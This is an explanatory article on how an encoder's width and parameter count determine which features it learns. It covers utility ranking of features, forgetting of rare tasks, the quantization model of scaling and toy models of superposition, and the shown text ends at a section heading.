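# How model capacity shapes the features that neural encoders learn

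## Encoders, capacity and features

A neural encoder is a neural network, or part of one, that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into a list of numbers for later parts of the network. The length of the list and the number of adjustable weights that produce it limit how many properties of the input those later parts can use. Researchers compare small encoders with large ones to learn which properties the small ones lose, and whether the large ones add finer distinctions, more abstract ones, or descriptions of the input as a whole.

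Networks with similar test accuracy can learn different features. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks were 64 and 2,048 neurons wide, and reached 83% and 82% accuracy respectively. Only the wide network's internal representations separated horses facing left from horses facing right. This distinction did not improve its accuracy, because no CIFAR-10 label depends on which way a horse faces.

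The numbers an encoder outputs are its activations. A layer with *d* neurons produces *d* activations for each input, so each input becomes a point in a *d*-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls the activation space.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" for an entry in that list only if the layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. A word embedding (the vector that a language model assigns to a word) doesn't meet this condition. A reversible linear transformation can change every entry of the embedding, and if the weights that read it reverse the transformation, the model computes exactly what it did before. There is therefore no reason to expect a single entry to mean something by itself. A layer that applies a nonlinear function to each entry doesn't allow its entries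 to be transformed freely in this way, which makes its axes special.

A direction is any weighted combination of the entries, and a neuron is the special case that lies along one axis. If an encoder represents features linearly, each feature has its own direction *W*. When two features are present with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂, the activation vector is *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂. The features may be complicated functions of the pixels or words, since only the step from features to activations has to be linear. An encoder can also hold more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Linearity is a working assumption, since some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* points out.

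"Feature" is the hardest of these words to pin down. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, mean a property of the input that most humans would recognise, and concede that the field has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues weigh up three candidates:

- Any function of the input could count, but that lets in mixtures such as "cat plus car".
- Any property that humans understand could count, but that shuts out, say, a chemical structure that a protein-folding network picked up before chemists did.
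- A feature could be whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They lean towards this one, while admitting that it is slightly circular.

The last definition is awkward for questions about size because it assumes that features separate into their own neurons as an encoder grows, which is part of what the experiments are meant to test. It is safer to define a feature more loosely, as a property of the input that an encoder represents, usually as a neuron or a direction.

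### Capacity, and the several meanings of size

Capacity is how much an encoder can represent. Baldi, in *On Neuronal Capacity*, defines it precisely as the logarithm of the number (or volume) of functions that a learning machine can implement. Nobody can count those functions for a large language model, so empirical work measures the most a model can memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts this limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites that figure alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, which was based on synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports roughly 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels.

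Within one set-up, capacity grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, but the number of bits per parameter varies more than fourfold between set-ups. Measuring capacity in bits also doesn't show which properties of the input take up those bits.

The effect of a network's size also depends on how much training data it has. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that very wide or very deep image networks develop many consecutive layers with almost identical representations. When they used a smaller training set, narrower networks developed the same pattern.

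A model's size can mean its width, depth or parameter count, which don't always increase together. Width is the number of neurons or dimensions in a layer, depth is the number of layers, and parameter count is the total number of weights. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of language models built for research on scale. Its model with 410 million parameters has 24 layers of width 1,024, while its model with 1 billion has 16 layers of width 2,048. If a feature appears in the second model but not in the first, the cause could be the greater width, the additional parameters or the smaller number of layers. The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters are easier to compare, because both have 24 layers and the larger one is twice as wide.

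A bottleneck dimension is the width of one deliberately narrow layer. Theorists like to vary it because this isolates the effect of having too few dimensions from other factors. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), *n* features pass through a hidden space with fewer than *n* dimensions, and "model width" means only the dimension of that space. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, use "width" in much the same way for an encoder that projects its input onto *N* directions, which separate decoders then read.

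Dictionary size usually describes the tool used to study a model, rather than the model itself. It is the number of units, or latents, in a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to break down the activations of the first. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the same language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The nominal dictionary size can overstate how many latents are in use. In the largest dictionary, only about 12 million were alive at the end of training, meaning they fired at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads).

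### Broad, abstract and global features

The phrase "high-level feature" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A feature can be broad in the sense that it covers a large category. Templeton and colleagues found one such latent, which responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. They also found a specialised latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and, when strongly active, to essentially nothing else.

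A feature can also be called abstract because it follows meaning rather than wording. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone. One active latent fires on the word "alone" wherever it occurs. Another fires when someone expresses a need for time to themselves, even in sentences that never use the word.

A feature can also be called global because it describes the whole input. In text, being written in French is a global property of a passage, while a capital letter at the start of a word is a local one. In images, the kind of scene is global and an edge in one corner is local.

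These contrasts can be hard to separate. A neuron for French text and a neuron for French nouns differ in the size of their category, but also in extent, since a noun is a single word and a language belongs to a whole passage. Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested for the language of a passage by averaging each neuron's activation over all the passage's tokens, which makes a French-noun neuron look much like a French-verb neuron. They could still infer something about category size from the pattern of errors. A neuron that fires only on French nouns is a precise detector of French, because almost everything it flags is French, but it misses most French words.

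A feature can be both specialised and abstract, and the bridge latent is the standard example. Templeton and colleagues fed the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although they trained the dictionary only on text. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a short public note on the finding, describes the feature as a specific combination of neurons, that is, a direction. A feature can also be broad but concrete, such as one for capitalised words.

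How often a feature occurs in the data is distinct from how specialised it is. The chemical elements are about equally narrow categories, but writers mention some constantly and others hardly ever. Templeton and colleagues almost always found latents for the frequently mentioned elements, and did not find them for those that the training text mentions rarely or never. Rarity and specialisation are easy to confuse because a narrow category can never be more frequent than a broad one that contains it, but the claim that small encoders lose rare features is different from the claim that they lose specialised ones. Huang and colleagues also treat frequency separately in their mathematics, where a feature's value is the frequency of the task it serves multiplied by the variance it explains within that task.

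### How researchers look inside

In manual inspection, a person looks at the inputs from a large collection that most activate a neuron or direction, and guesses what they have in common. The guess depends on how far down the ranking the person reads. For example, the bridge latent activates more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments.

Feature visualisation creates a synthetic image by adjusting its pixels step by step until a chosen neuron or direction in a trained network responds strongly. Gilboa and Gur-Ari used a variant, the activation atlas, which makes such images for averages of real activation vectors and arranges them as a map. The images depend partly on the constraints used to keep them legible.

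A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations and researcher-supplied labels to predict the label for new inputs. If it predicts well, the activations carry the property in an easily readable form. Probes find only properties that researchers have labelled, and they can detect a related property instead of the intended one. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words may detect only the broader property "person".

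A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It maps an activation vector *x* to a long list of latent activations *f*ᵢ(*x*), nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs *x* as *x̂*, the sum of the latents' learned directions *W*ᵢ, each scaled by its latent's activation. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*)‖*W*ᵢ‖, where the first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises latent activations, and λ sets the strength of the second penalty. Someone still has to work out what each latent represents, generally by inspection.

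### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a probe finds a French-noun neuron in a large language model and none in a small one. Size is only one possible explanation.

Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order, with the same batch size and for about 300 billion tokens each. Differences between the models therefore can't be due to different training text.

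The effect of width can also depend on how long the networks have trained. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) found that sufficiently wide networks of different widths agree early in training, even in their predictions on individual test inputs. On an easy image task, the agreement lasted to the end of training. On ImageNet (a much harder image collection) and on language modelling, the narrower networks fell behind as training went on. The agreement held under the scheme that Vyas and colleagues chose for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, but broke down under the standard one.

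Even after equal training, a small model may have a higher loss than a larger one because it is undertrained, in which case more data would let it catch up, or because it cannot reach the larger model's loss on any amount of data. Huang and colleagues separate these cases, and only the second is a limit of size. Telling them apart requires training the small model until it stops improving. In their toy experiments, they checked that up to ten times more training brought no further gain.

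Comparing networks of equal accuracy helps avoid attributing to size what comes from being better at the task. Nguyen and colleagues compared 100 deep networks with 100 wide ones whose average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was statistically indistinguishable, and the two groups still made different mistakes. They needed so many because even networks of identical design differ due to their random starting weights. On an easy task, networks of different sizes can have both the same training and the same accuracy. A larger language model will normally score better than a smaller one trained on the same data, so the experimenter has to choose whether to match training or accuracy.

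The measuring instrument should also stay the same, which is difficult because a fixed method can favor larger or smaller models. A probe that may pick any single neuron has four times as many candidates in a layer four times as wide, so it will more often find a decent match by luck, although testing on fresh data removes some of this advantage. Sparse autoencoders can have the opposite bias. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found separate latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A dictionary of the same size, trained on a larger model with more to represent, would presumably miss more, which could make the larger model look coarser than it is.

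## Which features an encoder keeps when it has too few dimensions

An encoder of width *N* has at most *N* perpendicular directions. If the data contain more useful features than that, and each feature needs its own direction, training has to leave some out. Huang and colleagues prove an exact rule for which features a linear encoder leaves out in a network that learns a mixture of tasks.

### Ranking features by utility

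In this model, one encoder serves every task, and each task has its own decoder. The input *x* is a list of independent random numbers. Task *k* makes up a fraction πₖ of the training examples, and its targets are linear functions of *x*. The eigenvectors of the task's covariance matrix *C*ₖ are the input directions the task depends on, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance in the targets that its direction accounts for. The encoder passes on the part of *x* that lies along its own *N* directions and discards the rest.

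Hold the encoder's directions fixed for a moment. The best decoder for task *k* recovers everything about the targets that the encoder passed on, so the error that remains is the variance in the discarded directions:

ℓₖ = Tr[(*I* − *P*)*C*ₖ]

Here *P* is the projection onto the encoder's directions, and the trace, Tr, adds up variance over directions. Weighting each task's error by its frequency and summing gives the total loss:

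*L* = Tr(*M*) − Tr(*PM*), where *M* = Σₖ πₖ*C*ₖ

Only the second term depends on the encoder, so the best encoder maximizes Tr(*PM*). Ky Fan's 1949 theorem gives this maximum as the sum of the *N* largest eigenvalues of *M*. The encoder reaches it when its directions span the corresponding eigenvectors, and the remaining loss is the sum of the other eigenvalues.

In Huang and colleagues' simulations, no two tasks depend on the same direction, so each eigenvector of *M* belongs to a single task. Its eigenvalue is the task's frequency times the variance that the feature explains within the task. This product is the feature's utility. A feature that explains 10 units of variance in a task with 1% of the data has a utility of 0.1, and so does a feature that explains 0.2 units in a task with half of the data. The encoder keeps the *N* features with the highest utility. An extra dimension adds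 the feature with the next-highest utility and keeps the earlier ones.

If several tasks depend on the same direction, their contributions to *M* add up. A feature that many tasks use can therefore rank high even if it explains little in each of them, and most of the advantage of broad features comes from this.

### A worked example

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose to illustrate the learning of categories. A slightly extended version of its data set, in which each item has three properties, illustrates the ranking. All four items grow. The animals also move, and the plants have roots. Finally, the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

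Each item is now a list of seven ones and zeros. The encoder compresses the list to *N* numbers, and a linear decoder tries to rebuild the list from them. If every item counts as one task, *M* is Σᵢ πᵢ*p*ᵢ*p*ᵢᵀ, where *p*ᵢ is the list for item *i* and πᵢ is its share of the data.

The eigenvalues come from counting shared properties. Each item shares three properties with itself, two with the other member of its kingdom, and one with each item in the other kingdom. When each item makes up a quarter of the data, the direction common to all four has an eigenvalue of (3 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75. The direction that separates animals from plants has an eigenvalue of (3 + 2 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0.75, and the one that separates canary from salmon has an eigenvalue of (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. The second column below comes from the same calculation with unequal frequencies.

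| Direction | Each item 25% of the data | Each animal 45%, each plant 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 1.75 | 2.29 |
| Animals against plants | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Oak against rose | 0.25 | 0.05 |

When all items are equally frequent, an encoder of width 1 gives every item the same number. An encoder of width 2 separates animals from plants but gives the canary and the salmon identical codes, so the decoder reconstructs both with the features "grows" and "moves" and with half values for "flies" and "swims."

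With unequal frequencies, the encoder uses its second dimension to distinguish the canary from the salmon. It rebuilds both animals almost perfectly, with a squared error below 0.01 out of a possible 3, while the error on each plant is about 2.5. It gives the oak and the rose the same code. It still keeps some of the difference between animals and plants, because the first direction has tilted towards the common items and responds more than twice as strongly to an animal as to a plant. The two rankings cross when each animal makes up 40% of the data and each plant 10%.

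A narrow encoder keeps the features that reduce the average error most. These are often broad, since a broad feature helps with many items, but in a lopsided data set a specialised feature can reduce the error more than a broad one.

### Why broad distinctions usually rank high

To work out how general the advantage of broad distinctions is, Saxe and colleagues generated artificial items on a family tree, in which each property passes from parent to child with a small chance of changing along every branch. They calculated the singular values of the resulting data, which measure how strongly each distinction links items to properties. Distinctions near the root always had larger singular values than those near the leaves.

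They studied the order in which a linear network with one hidden layer learns distinctions. It learns a distinction with singular value *s* in a time of roughly (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε), where τ sets the overall speed and ε is the small starting value. The network therefore learns strong distinctions first, often in sudden steps. Partway through training, it predicts for a while that a salmon can fly, because it has learned about animals but not yet about the difference between birds and fish. A fully trained encoder of width 2 makes the same error in the example above. The number of hidden neurons also limits how many distinctions the network can learn, so a wide network early in training and a narrow one at the end can have much the same coarse features.

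The order in which a network learns distinctions depends on its depth, and it matches their ranking by width only if the network has a hidden layer. Without one, the network learns all the distinctions at about the same time, whatever their singular values. The ranking by width describes the best solution that *N* dimensions allow, so it holds regardless of how training reaches that solution.

An encoder can also drop broad distinctions when all items are equally frequent. In the four-item example, this would happen if the canary resembled the oak more than it resembled the salmon, because the largest differences would then be within the kingdoms. Saxe and colleagues constructed similarity patterns of this sort, including one in which intermediate categories such as "bird" get the largest singular values and another in which the most specific categories do.

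They also give a formula for how easily a network can pick a category out of noisy data. For a category with *K*ₒ items and *K*_f characteristic properties, in a data set of *N*ₒ items and *N*_f properties, its coherence is

SNR × *K*ₒ*K*_f / √(*N*ₒ*N*_f)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often the properties occur inside the category than outside it. At a coherence of 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. This threshold comes from noise and has nothing to do with width, but the formula is a useful corrective to the idea that the number of members is what counts. A category of 10 items with 160 distinctive properties is exactly as coherent as one of 160 items with 10.

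### Testing the ranking

Huang and colleagues trained networks of many widths on mixtures of 32 regression tasks, where each task's frequency fell off as a power of its rank. In the simplest version, each task depended on a single direction, so the theory predicted that a network of width *N* would learn only the *N* most frequent tasks. They tried 17 widths between 1 and 64, and the width at which each task was first learned matched the prediction as closely as their spacing allowed.

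In the fuller version, each task depended on several directions of decreasing importance. The measured losses again followed the formula, and wider networks improved most on the rare tasks, including one that made up only 0.25% of the data. But networks can learn some features of a rare task before they have learned all the features of common ones. When feature importance declined most slowly in the rarest task, that task's third feature ranked above some minor features of more frequent tasks by frequency times variance. The networks learned it before those minor features, an order that frequency alone failed to predict.

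Tasks that fell below the cut-off for a given width stayed at the level of guessing the average, and longer training didn't change this.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes the end of training but doesn't explain how a network learns from examples that appear once in several hundred, with updates for other tasks in between. To explain this, Huang and colleagues examine gradients, the changes to the weights computed from each batch of examples.

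A task changes the encoder only through the error that is left on it. Let *M*_F be the part of *M* that comes from the frequent tasks, and let the residual δ = Tr[(*I* − *P*)*M*_F] be the part of their variance that the encoder still misses. The size of their combined gradient *G*_F obeys

‖*G*_F‖ ≤ 2√(λ₁δ)

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of *M*_F. If the residual shrinks by a factor of 100, the ceiling on the gradient shrinks by a factor of 10. A wide encoder can make the residual small, because the best it can do is to leave out only the frequent-task features that rank below the *N*th.

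The bound is only an upper limit, so a large residual does not guarantee a large gradient. A narrow encoder that has settled on the best solution for the frequent tasks also has a combined gradient of zero, despite its large residual. The difference between narrow and wide encoders appears after a rare example disturbs this solution.

Suppose that the disturbance tilts the encoder's least useful direction, which serves a frequent-task feature with utility μ_N, by an angle θ towards a rare feature with utility *u*. The total loss then changes by

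(μ_N − *u*) sin²θ

If the rare feature has the lower utility, any tilt raises the loss, and training eventually reverses it. If it has the higher utility, the tilt lowers the loss, and the rare feature takes over the direction. The critical width for a rare feature is therefore the smallest *N* at which μ_N ≤ *u*. For example, if the frequent-task features have utilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04 and the rare feature has a utility of 0.06, the critical width is 4.

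The reversal can happen quickly. Huang and colleagues work through the case of a single neuron and two tasks with perpendicular directions. A rare example tilts the neuron by a small angle θ₀ towards the rare task. After *G* updates on the common task, at learning rate η, the remaining tilt is about

θ₀e^(−2η*G*)

With a learning rate of 0.01, about 14% of the tilt is left after 100 common updates, and almost nothing after 500. The next rare example then starts again from nearly zero, so the network keeps updating and forgetting. With two neurons, each neuron learns one task and this cycle stops.

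The calculation assumes that the common task has a utility of 1. In a wider encoder, the tilted direction serves a much less useful feature, and the exponent shrinks in proportion to that feature's utility. If the utility is 0.01, the same 100 updates leave 98% of the tilt.

To separate the effect of forgetting from that of frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then supplied the missing examples in one batch. The rare task's share of the data was the same in every run, and only the gap between encounters varied, up to 1,280 steps. They measured how much of the task's signal the encoder captured and subtracted what *N* random directions would capture, because a random encoder of width 256 already captures a quarter of the signal in their 1,024-dimensional inputs.

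Encoders of every width retained less of the rare task when the gaps between encounters were longer, and the drop was far steeper in the narrow networks. The task's long-run frequency didn't change, so its utility didn't either. The ranking alone would therefore predict the same result for every gap, which makes this experiment the best evidence that forgetting between encounters has its own effect.

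### Rare tasks in language models

Language models are nonlinear, and nobody knows how often most tasks occur in their training text. To have known frequencies to work with, Huang and colleagues invented two tasks that ordinary text doesn't contain and mixed them into the training data at chosen rates.

The experiments used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each assigned a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model reads two of these tokens and predicts a third token that indicates whether the first value is smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, it predicts the token whose value is the sum of the two, wrapping around at 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The models were trained on half of them, and the other half tested whether they had learned the rule or only memorised examples.

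The models use the design of OLMo, an openly published family of language models. They have nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and were trained on up to 210 billion tokens from Dolma, a public text collection. All but the smallest have 16 layers, so the models with 20 million or more parameters differ mainly in width, which rises from 192 to 4,096. The invented examples appeared at rates ranging from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a run of 50,000 batches contains only about 5,000 of them.

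Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies. They also did better on the unseen pairs, so they weren't just memorising better. Modular addition was harder. Only the larger models, at the higher frequencies, showed grokking, a sudden move from memorised answers to the general rule long after the model gets the training examples right. Spacing had an effect here too, with higher loss on the task when the examples came in groups (up to 100 examples every 100 batches) than when the same number were spread evenly.

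Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search to test whether the larger models also had more of the relevant features. This method looks for a small subspace of the activations where swapping the contents between two examples changes the answer predictably. For the comparison task, they found a single direction in the first layer that ordered the tokens by hidden value. Transplanting one token's position along this direction into another example produced the expected new answer 96% of the time. This showed that the model was using the direction, which a probe alone couldn't have established.

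They then tested how well linear regression could recover this ordering from each model. Every regression used the model's first 50 principal components as inputs, so wider models had no advantage from having more neurons. The ordering was clearer in larger models and in models trained on the task more often.

For modular addition, the relevant features are Fourier modes, wave-like patterns over the values 0 to 99 that networks can combine to add numbers on a circle. Larger models also had more of these modes, but the count is a total over all layers, which puts the smallest model at a disadvantage because it has only eight layers.

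The gradient measurements are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues calculated the gradient that would improve performance on the comparison task over all 10,000 pairs, using the first-layer neurons most involved in that task. They compared this gradient with those from actual training batches using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Model | Whole batch against the reference, when the batch contains the task | Ordinary text against the reference |
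|---|---|---|
| 20 million | swings widely between batches | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300 million | 0.04 ± 0.04 | close to 0 |
| 1 billion | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary text produces gradients almost perpendicular to the task's, so it barely changes these neurons' contribution to the task. In the 20-million-parameter model the two often overlap, which Huang and colleagues read as interference. But their average similarity of 0.10 is positive, meaning the gradients push partly in the same direction, so the average alone doesn't show that ordinary text undoes what the small model has learned. The large swings from batch to batch support their reading better, since they mean that ordinary text keeps changing the task's neurons.

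### An earlier account of ordered learning

An earlier paper, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), proposed that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. Under this proposal, a well-trained network first learns the quanta that help with the most predictions, and its size determines how many it learns.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* proposes an explanation for why the loss of language models falls smoothly with size, as a power law, when particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. It treats what a model learns as discrete units, called quanta, and the smooth curve as an average over the many small jumps from learning each one. Suppose that the *k*th quantum helps with a fraction of examples proportional to *k*^−(α+1). A network that has learned the first *n* quanta then has a remaining loss proportional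 to *n*^−α, because it still gets wrong the examples that need a later quantum. If each quantum takes up *C* parameters, a network with *N* parameters learns about *N*/*C* of them, and its loss falls as *N*^−α.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on 500 artificial subtasks. Each required the network to compute whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, and extra bits indicated which subtask applied. They varied the width of a one-layer network from 10 to 500 neurons. Wider networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and each subtask had a rough network size below which the network failed and above which it succeeded. The order was noisier than in their experiments with more data, which they attribute to differences in the random starting weights.

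Both theories rank what a network can learn, and a larger network gets further down the ranking. In the quanta model, a network learns each quantum completely or not at all, every quantum takes the same number of parameters, and frequency alone decides the order. In the linear model, a task breaks up into several features of unequal value, so as a network grows it can learn part of a common task, then the main feature of a rare task, and then the common task's finer details.

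Real language models mostly seem to learn features gradually and in parallel. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across seven Pythia models. On some tokens it dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta, or discrete units of knowledge and skill, and acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat the process as smooth. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their model and concludes that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. Probing gives some support to the view that features are learned in order, since Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for certain features only in Pythia models above a certain size.

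A more direct test of the power law was inconclusive. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model according to the similarity of their gradients, treating each group as a quantum. Their theory implied that group sizes would fall off with an exponent of about −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of parameter count well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps.

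### Other explanations for the advantage of size

Huang and colleagues designed their simulation so that every network could learn any one of the tasks on its own. This rules out the explanation that the small networks in their simulation couldn't represent the solutions to the harder individual tasks. A narrow network still can't represent all the tasks at once, because together they need more than *N* directions, and the data determine which ones it leaves out.

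Another alternative is sample efficiency: larger models may get more out of each example, so that small ones are merely undertrained. The standard formula for scaling suggests that extra data wouldn't close the gap completely. It gives the loss of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens as

*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

More data reduces only the last term. If α is 0.34, a commonly used estimate, the middle term is about 2.2 times as large for a model with a tenth of the parameters, however long it trains. Huang and colleagues offer this argument only as motivation, because power laws may not hold for unlimited data.

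Their OLMo runs give more direct evidence, which favours a different explanation at each end of the frequency range. They compared models of different sizes when each had reached the same loss on ordinary text. At the higher frequencies, from about 10 to 100 examples per batch, the models had nearly the same loss on the comparison task, so greater size had only made them learn faster. At one example per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving.

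In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with the Pythia architecture on web text mixed with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. When they held the proportion of biographies fixed and increased the model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, recall of these details stayed near zero up to a certain size, then rose steeply to above 60%. That size was larger when biographies made up less of the data.

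Gu and colleagues then trained a 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times their usual amount, with biographies making up 20% of the data. The model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. The number of steps needed to reach a given level of recall grew at least exponentially as the biographies' share of the data shrank, so in practice extra training could not make up for small model size.

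Gu and colleagues explain their recall results as a packing problem. A model with limited capacity does best by using each unit of it where that reduces the loss most, and a small model gains more from learning additional patterns in web text than from storing biographies. Each biography reduces the loss by about the same amount, so nearly all of them become worth storing at about the same model size. This is the same utility ranking, with capacity measured in bits instead of directions. Gu and colleagues measured recall and didn't examine internal features, so their results support the ranking but don't show how the models represent the facts.

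The packing account also predicts that a small model should remember more biographies if some are removed from its training data. If biographies keep the same share of the data, each remaining one appears more often, which raises its value relative to web text. Gu and colleagues confirmed this on both invented biographies and real ones from Wikipedia.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) trained a small model on English and Spanish, then on Spanish alone. They nearly eliminated the loss of English by penalising changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated itself. This method failed for a model that earlier training had brought close to its capacity, which could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Better training methods can therefore prevent some forgetting, but not the forgetting caused by a shortage of capacity.

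Huang and colleagues describe expressivity, sample efficiency and interference as complementary, and don't claim that their account of scaling is complete. They haven't tested models above 4 billion parameters, or models trained for far longer than usual. They varied only task frequency in the language models, because they had no good way to define the complexity of a natural task. They also chose frequencies similar to those of tasks the models learn from ordinary text, so tasks that are much rarer may behave differently.

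The derivation differs most from real networks in assuming that the encoder is linear. Under that assumption, an encoder of width *N* can keep exactly *N* features, but a nonlinear network can store more through superposition. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* mentions a rival explanation from an MIT team that attributes the scaling laws themselves to superposition.

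## How features come to share neurons

A linear decoder can recover at most *N* features from an encoder of width *N*. One nonlinear step in the decoder removes this limit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how with two features and a single dimension. Each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the other. The encoder outputs the first feature minus the second, which gives 1 when only the first is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 otherwise. The decoder outputs the first feature if this number is positive, the second if it is negative, and neither if it is 0. It is wrong only when both features are on and cancel, which happens with probability *p*².

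If two features share one dimension and each is independently on for 5% of inputs, both are on and cancel each other for one input in 400. An encoder that used the dimension for the first feature alone would miss the second on one input in 20. However, the best linear decoder for the shared code recovers only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

This is the simplest case of superposition. It works well only if the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Many properties of text and images are sparse. For instance, few words in a text refer to any particular person.

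### A network that can drop features or share them

Elhage and colleagues built a small network to find out when training produces this kind of sharing. Its input *x* is a list of *n* numbers that stand for features. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to *m* numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and then tries to rebuild it:

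*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants called biases. The weights are tied, which means that the same matrix *W* compresses the input and, transposed, decompresses it. Each feature therefore has a single direction *W*ᵢ for both steps. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance *I*ᵢ that stands in for how much a real task would depend on it:

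*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, training has to balance two costs:

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ)²

The network's reconstruction error has two parts. One comes from representing features weakly or not at all. The other is interference, the error that one feature causes in the reconstruction of another when their directions overlap. In the linear network, representing an extra feature never removes more error than its interference adds. The network therefore follows the utility ranking again, storing the *m* most important features in perpendicular directions and dropping the others.

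The ReLU makes some interference harmless. When feature *i* alone is active, at full strength, the error it causes in feature *j* is ReLU(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)². This is zero if the two directions point away from each other and the bias isn't positive. A slightly negative bias also removes the error from small positive overlaps, though it weakens real signals too. Most of the remaining error comes from several features being active at once, which rarely happens in sparse data.

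Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 30% less important than the one before. With dense inputs, where every feature is always active, the networks kept the five most important features and ignored the other 15, as the linear version does. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them by arranging them in pairs that point in opposite directions. The networks paired the less important features first, and the most important ones only at high sparsity.

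### Ignored, shared or given a dimension

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes using two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1 and varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the fraction of inputs on which each feature is active, from 100% down to 1%. The network represented only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions.

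A short calculation shows roughly where the borders lie. Let *p* be the probability that a feature is active and *I* the importance of the second feature. Ignoring the second feature and always guessing its average costs *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4), and dropping the first costs *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Storing them in opposite directions costs nothing unless both are active. The error on each is then the smaller of their two values, so the average cost is *p*²(1 + *I*)/6. Comparing the three costs gives the following borders:

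| Importance of the second feature | The two features share if each is active on | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 16% of inputs | the network ignores the second feature |
| 1 | under 57% of inputs | the network ignores one of the two |
| 10 | under 16% of inputs | the second feature takes the dimension |

Features share neurons most easily when they are similarly important. If one feature matters ten times as much as another, the harm that interference does to the first outweighs the benefit of sharing to the second. The trained networks also switched abruptly from one outcome to another, which Elhage and colleagues compare to a phase change in physics.

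### Measuring a feature's share

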